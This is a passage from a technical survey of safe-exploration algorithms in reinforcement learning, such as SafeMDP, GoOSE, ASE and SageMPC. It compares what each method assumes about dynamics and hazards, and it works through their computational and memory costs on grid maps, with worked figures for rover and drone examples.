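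*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) starts from a set of possible next states for every move, which must include the true one. The agent knows which states are forbidden and makes a move only if it can go on avoiding them forever, whichever possible next state turns out to be right. It need not be able to return to its starting point. Yang and colleagues prove that some continuity assumption is necessary, because the agent can enlarge its safe zone only by using data from inside the zone to rule out possible next states for moves outside it.

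Their algorithm had no safety violations on three control tasks, but its exploration was very sensitive to the estimate of the Lipschitz constant. A high estimate keeps the agent safe but can nearly stop it exploring. On a simple system whose true constant was 1.73, the algorithm found the entire safe zone with estimates of 1.73 and 1.9, but only 1 per cent of it with 2.0, which is 16 per cent too high.

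### Unknown and random moves

When moves are both unknown and random, the agent has to learn every state that a move could lead to, including rare ones. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) assumes that each possible next state has a probability of at least τ, a known number. If τ is 0.1, trying a move 66 times brings the chance of missing a particular next state below one in a thousand, and if τ is 0.01, this takes 688 tries.

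The agent cannot try dangerous moves even once, so it also needs analogies, which are measures of how closely the outcomes of one move match those of another. The paper's example is a tightrope walker who practises on a rope a few feet off the ground. For each move on the way back from a new state, the agent must already know a safe move whose outcome probabilities differ from that move's by at most τ/4 in total.

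Under these assumptions, their algorithm, ASE, has a probability of at least 1 − δ of never taking a dangerous action, however long it runs, and it acts nearly optimally in all but a limited number of steps. The limit is so large that with 1,000 states, a discount factor of 0.99, an accuracy of 0.1 and all constants set to 1, the formula calls for more than 200 trillion tries of each action in each state. Roderick and colleagues say the bound is not meant to be tight. In their two test environments, ASE never reached an unsafe state, while three standard algorithms without safety checks reached between 83 and 5,016 on average.

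*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) treats systems that move continuously in time under random disturbances, such as a drone in gusty wind. The agent runs each control setting it tests many times from the same starting conditions, and estimates the probabilities of staying in a known safe region and of ending where a reset is possible. Kernel confidence bounds, much like those for q, extend the estimates to untried settings.

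The reset replaces a certified way back, and both probabilities only have to exceed chosen levels, the strictest of which was 90 per cent in the experiments. The safety level applies to each moment separately. If a different tenth of the flights were outside the safe region at each moment, every moment would still meet the 90 per cent level, but most flights would eventually leave the region.

The methods differ mainly in what the agent knows beforehand:

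| | Where moves lead | What is dangerous | Basis for judging untried states or moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMDP and GoOSE | Known | Learned | Smoothness of q |
| Shinde and colleagues | Known probabilities | Learned | Smoothness of q |
| Bıyık and colleagues | Learned, deterministic | Having no sure way back | Lipschitz constants for moves |
| Yang and colleagues | Learned, deterministic | Known | Initial sets of landings and a Lipschitz constant |
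| Roderick and colleagues | Learned, random | Known | Analogies between moves |
| Brogat-Motte and colleagues | Learned, random | Known | Smoothness across controls |

None of these methods learns both a separate safety value and the transitions. A rover on unfamiliar sand would need to learn both, because it doesn't know how steep the next slope is or how far it will slide. To measure the slope, it would also have to get to a place it can't be sure of reaching.

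## What limits the size of the problem

After every reading, the agent has to update its bounds and sets for the whole map, even if it knows exactly where its moves lead. This is easy on the 8,400 squares of SafeMDP's Mars test, but the computation grows quickly with the number of states and readings and becomes impractical beyond three or four dimensions.

### The work in one round

The example here is a map of 100 by 100 one-metre squares, which gives n = 10,000 states with four moves from each, after t = 500 readings. The table gives the number of multiplications for the GP and the number of comparisons for the other steps.

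| Step | Plain method | Count | Faster method | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update the GP's matrix | t³/6 | 21 million | t² | 0.25 million |
| Predict at every state | n·t²/2 | 1,250 million | n·t | 5 million |
| Certify with L | up to n² | 100 million | nearby pairs only | 0.5 million |
| Find expanders | up to n²/4 | 25 million | nearby pairs only | 0.5 million |
| Check return paths | up to 4n² | 400 million | 4n | 0.04 million |
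| Find the shortest path | 4n·log₂ n | 0.5 million | 4n | 0.04 million |

Prediction takes most of the computation with either method. The variance formula needs about t²/2 multiplications per state after t readings, so prediction takes more computation than the pair checks for certification once t exceeds √(2n), or about 140 readings here.

The faster method of prediction gives exactly the same numbers. The agent keeps each state's mean and variance from the previous round and corrects them for the new reading. If c(s, s*) is the GP's covariance between s and the newly measured state s* before the reading, then

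σ_t²(s) = σ_{t−1}²(s) − c(s, s*)² / (σ_{t−1}²(s*) + σ²)

Each covariance takes about t multiplications. Over 500 rounds, the total for prediction falls from about 200 billion multiplications to 1.3 billion. At a billion multiplications per second, the time falls from three and a half minutes to just over a second.

The return operator can take up to n passes, and each pass checks all 40,000 links, which gives the 400 million link checks in the table. A single search backwards from Ŝ_{t−1} finds the same states and checks each link once. When moves are random, the agent may have to repeat the check up to about n times, since each repeat except the last removes at least one state.

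Finding the shortest path takes little compute because every move has the same weight. The agent can use breadth-first search, which doesn't need the priority queue that Dijkstra's algorithm uses.

### Shortcuts and their effect on the guarantee

In the Mars experiment, Turchetta and colleagues certified states directly from the GP's confidence intervals. On the example map, this replaces up to 100 million pair checks with 10,000 comparisons. It preserves the safety argument but not the proof of completeness.

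Finding expanders still required comparing pairs of states. Ignoring distant pairs doesn't change the result if the cut-off is long enough, because a state with upper bound u can certify only states within a distance of (u − h)/L. With u = 2, h = 0 and L = 0.5, that distance is 4 metres, and a circle of that radius contains 49 squares. A shorter cut-off would still be safe, but the agent might overlook expanders and stop too early.

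An implementation could also skip predictions far from the latest reading, where the GP hardly changes. If the intervals are valid, this is safe, because an old interval that contained q still contains it. It is riskier with a fixed β and no intersection of successive intervals, since a distant state could stay certified when an updated prediction would no longer certify it. Skipping would also save little computation on the Mars map. With a length scale of 14.5 metres, heights 30 metres apart still have a correlation of about 0.12, and a circle with a 30-metre radius covers a third of the map.

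The GP's matrix also grows with the number of readings, and after 10,000 readings it has 100 million entries. An agent can average repeated readings of one state into a single, more precise reading without changing the posterior, so the matrix needs to grow only with the number of different states measured. According to *Multi-Agent Safe Planning with Gaussian Processes* (Zhu, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2020), the computation for a GP update is cubic in that number, though approximations can make it linear or even constant. However, the certificates assume the exact posterior, and an approximation that understated the uncertainty could send the agent into a dangerous state.

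### Memory and dimensions

The simplest way to check pairs is to store a table of all the distances. In double precision, each entry takes 8 bytes. If a grid has 100 points along each dimension, the numbers grow as follows:

| Dimensions | States | Distance table | Multiplications to update predictions at t = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 KB | 50,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 0.8 GB | 5 million |
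| 3 | 1 million | 8 TB | 500 million |
| 4 | 100 million | 80 PB | 50 billion |

On a regular grid, the program can calculate each distance from the coordinates, so it doesn't need the table, but the number of states still grows with each added dimension. A car's position, heading and speed make four dimensions, and updating the predictions would take about 50 seconds per round at a billion multiplications per second. A drone's position and velocity make six dimensions, or a trillion states, and just storing a lower and an upper bound for each would take 16 TB. GoOSE took less computing time per iteration than SafeMDP, but it also keeps bounds for every state.

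Hamilton–Jacobi reachability has the same difficulty. According to Shih, Meier and Rai, in *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, its safe sets take so long to compute that engineers often compute them in advance, and the sets become inaccurate if the robot then behaves differently from the model.

Adding an action-state for each of the four moves multiplies the number of states by five. On the Mars map, a full distance table would grow from 0.56 GB to 14 GB.

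The GP's computation grows less, because the GP still models only the heights of the 8,400 squares. A move and its reverse have the same uncertainty, so the agent needs 16,610 variances, one for each pair of neighbouring squares. The SafeMDP code has a kernel, *DifferenceKernel*, for predicting the difference between two function values, which avoids a covariance matrix for the whole map with 70 million entries.

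### Comparison with the linear program

In Moldovan and Abbeel's method, uncertainty about the terrain makes it uncertain where moves lead. A rover's chance of getting home depends on many unknown heights and on how often its policy takes each step, so the planner must choose the actions in all states together. On the 50 by 100 grid with eight directions of movement, the linear program has about 40,000 variables, one for how often the rover takes each move in each square.

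SafeMDP determines which moves are certified safe before it searches for a return path, so the search involves no probabilities and no joint choice of actions. As a result, the agent cannot cross a slightly doubtful square, even on a route that is otherwise very safe.

The published experiments did not measure how much time the separation saves, but the times for the 2012 method show that a saving would matter more in simulation than on a real rover. At a required return probability of 0.98, planning with that method took 5.86 seconds per step, or about 24 hours for the 15,000 steps of the Mars simulation. A real rover needs about 1,000 seconds to drive across one of the 20-metre squares, so planning would add very little to its travel time.

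With one-metre squares, the same two-square-kilometre area would have 2 million states instead of 5,000. Even if planning time grew only in proportion to the number of states, planning each step would take 39 minutes, while the step itself takes 50 seconds. Updating SafeMDP's predictions on this map would take about a second at t = 500.

However, SafeMDP would need far more than 500 readings there. The area is 238 times the size of SafeMDP's Mars map, so at the same measurement density the agent would take about 125,000 readings. The GP's matrix would then fill 125 GB, and a prediction update would take about four minutes. Moldovan and Abbeel avoid this growth by treating the heights of different squares as independent and taking their prior from satellite data. On a large map, SafeMDP would have to use only the readings near each state. Leaving out readings can only increase the GP's standard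 deviation, so the agent would be more cautious, but the confidence bounds would have to hold for many local models at once.

### How fine the grid should be

A coarse grid keeps the number of states down but can hide hazards. Moldovan and Abbeel allowed climbs of up to 5 degrees, which is 1.75 metres over a 20-metre step. A step across flat ground with a vertical bank 1.5 metres high would therefore count as safe, although no rover could drive up the bank. They smoothed the satellite heights over about five metres before taking one value per square, and added the roughness lost in smoothing to that square's variance. This makes the planner more careful on rough ground, but a bank halfway between two grid points has little effect on the height or variance at either point.

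The extra margin of L·d/2 on the threshold, described earlier, accounts for the gaps between grid points but can rule out a lot of safe ground. With L = 0.5, reducing the margin from 0.25 to 0.05 means placing the grid points 20 centimetres apart instead of one metre. A 100 by 100 metre map then has 250,000 states instead of 10,000, and 625 times as many pairs of states. In three dimensions, the same change would multiply the states by 125 and the pairs by more than 15,000.

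A finer grid can also make SafeMDP take more rounds, however fast the computer, because its safe-and-returnable set grows by at most one step per round. To extend the set by 100 metres, it needs at least 100 rounds with one-metre squares and 500 with 20-centimetre squares. GoOSE avoids these extra rounds. The tighter limits on the number of readings discussed earlier do not depend on the grid, so a finer grid doesn't necessarily require more readings.

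### Planning without a grid

Prajapat and colleagues say that using discrete methods on continuous domains is "computationally intense" and a bottleneck for practical application. Their alternative, SageMPC, certifies only the route the vehicle is about to drive. An optimiser looks for a continuous path that starts at the vehicle's current position, passes through a place where q is uncertain by at least ε, and ends in a region already known to be safe. The GP's lower bound must stay at or above h along the whole path.

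If the program tests 200 points on a path after 500 readings, computing the variances takes about 25 million multiplications, whether the vehicle has two state variables or six. The optimiser may test hundreds of paths, but this still takes far less computation than predicting at a trillion states. The program also avoids searching the whole domain for the most uncertain place, because any place with enough uncertainty will do.

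In return, the designer has to supply an accurate model of how the vehicle moves, a bound B on the norm of q, a safe starting region and some regularity conditions on the sets of states the vehicle can reach. The confidence multiplier is the same as GoOSE's, so the objection by Fiedler and colleagues about small noise variances applies too. The search is less reliable than a search over a grid, because a numerical optimiser can fail to find a path that exists when the vehicle's dynamics are complicated. The vehicle would remain safe, but it could stop exploring too early, and the proof of completeness would not cover this case.

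Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues also plan a way back at every step in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, but they use a GP to learn the error in an approximate model of how the system moves. The planner surrounds each predicted state with an ellipsoid that should contain the true state. All the ellipsoids must satisfy the safety limits, and the last must lie inside a safe region. The designer has to know the limits in advance and provide a backup controller that keeps the system safe inside that region. SafeMDP requires neither, so the two methods solve different problems.

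Some methods look only one move ahead. Zhu and colleagues choose among the moves available from the current position and require that the agent can get back to ground known to be safe. They describe a return within one step, but their formal definition allows longer paths, and their operation count leaves out the work of computing those paths. On a continuous map, that work could easily be the largest part of the computation.

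*Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) describes an even smaller computation. At each moment, the controller evaluates the GP only at the current state and solves a quadratic program, a small optimisation problem, for the control inputs and one extra variable. It chooses the input closest to a standard controller's that keeps a Lyapunov function decreasing even in the worst case the GP allows. This function measures how far the system is from its target state. The designer has to supply it and an approximate linear model.

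The extra variable lets the controller violate the safety condition, with a penalty, when no permitted input satisfies it, so the guarantee holds only while that variable is zero. As long as V keeps falling, the system also cannot reach a state where V is higher than it was at the start. This suits a process that has to stay near a set point, but a rover with the same controller would never leave the area around its seed.
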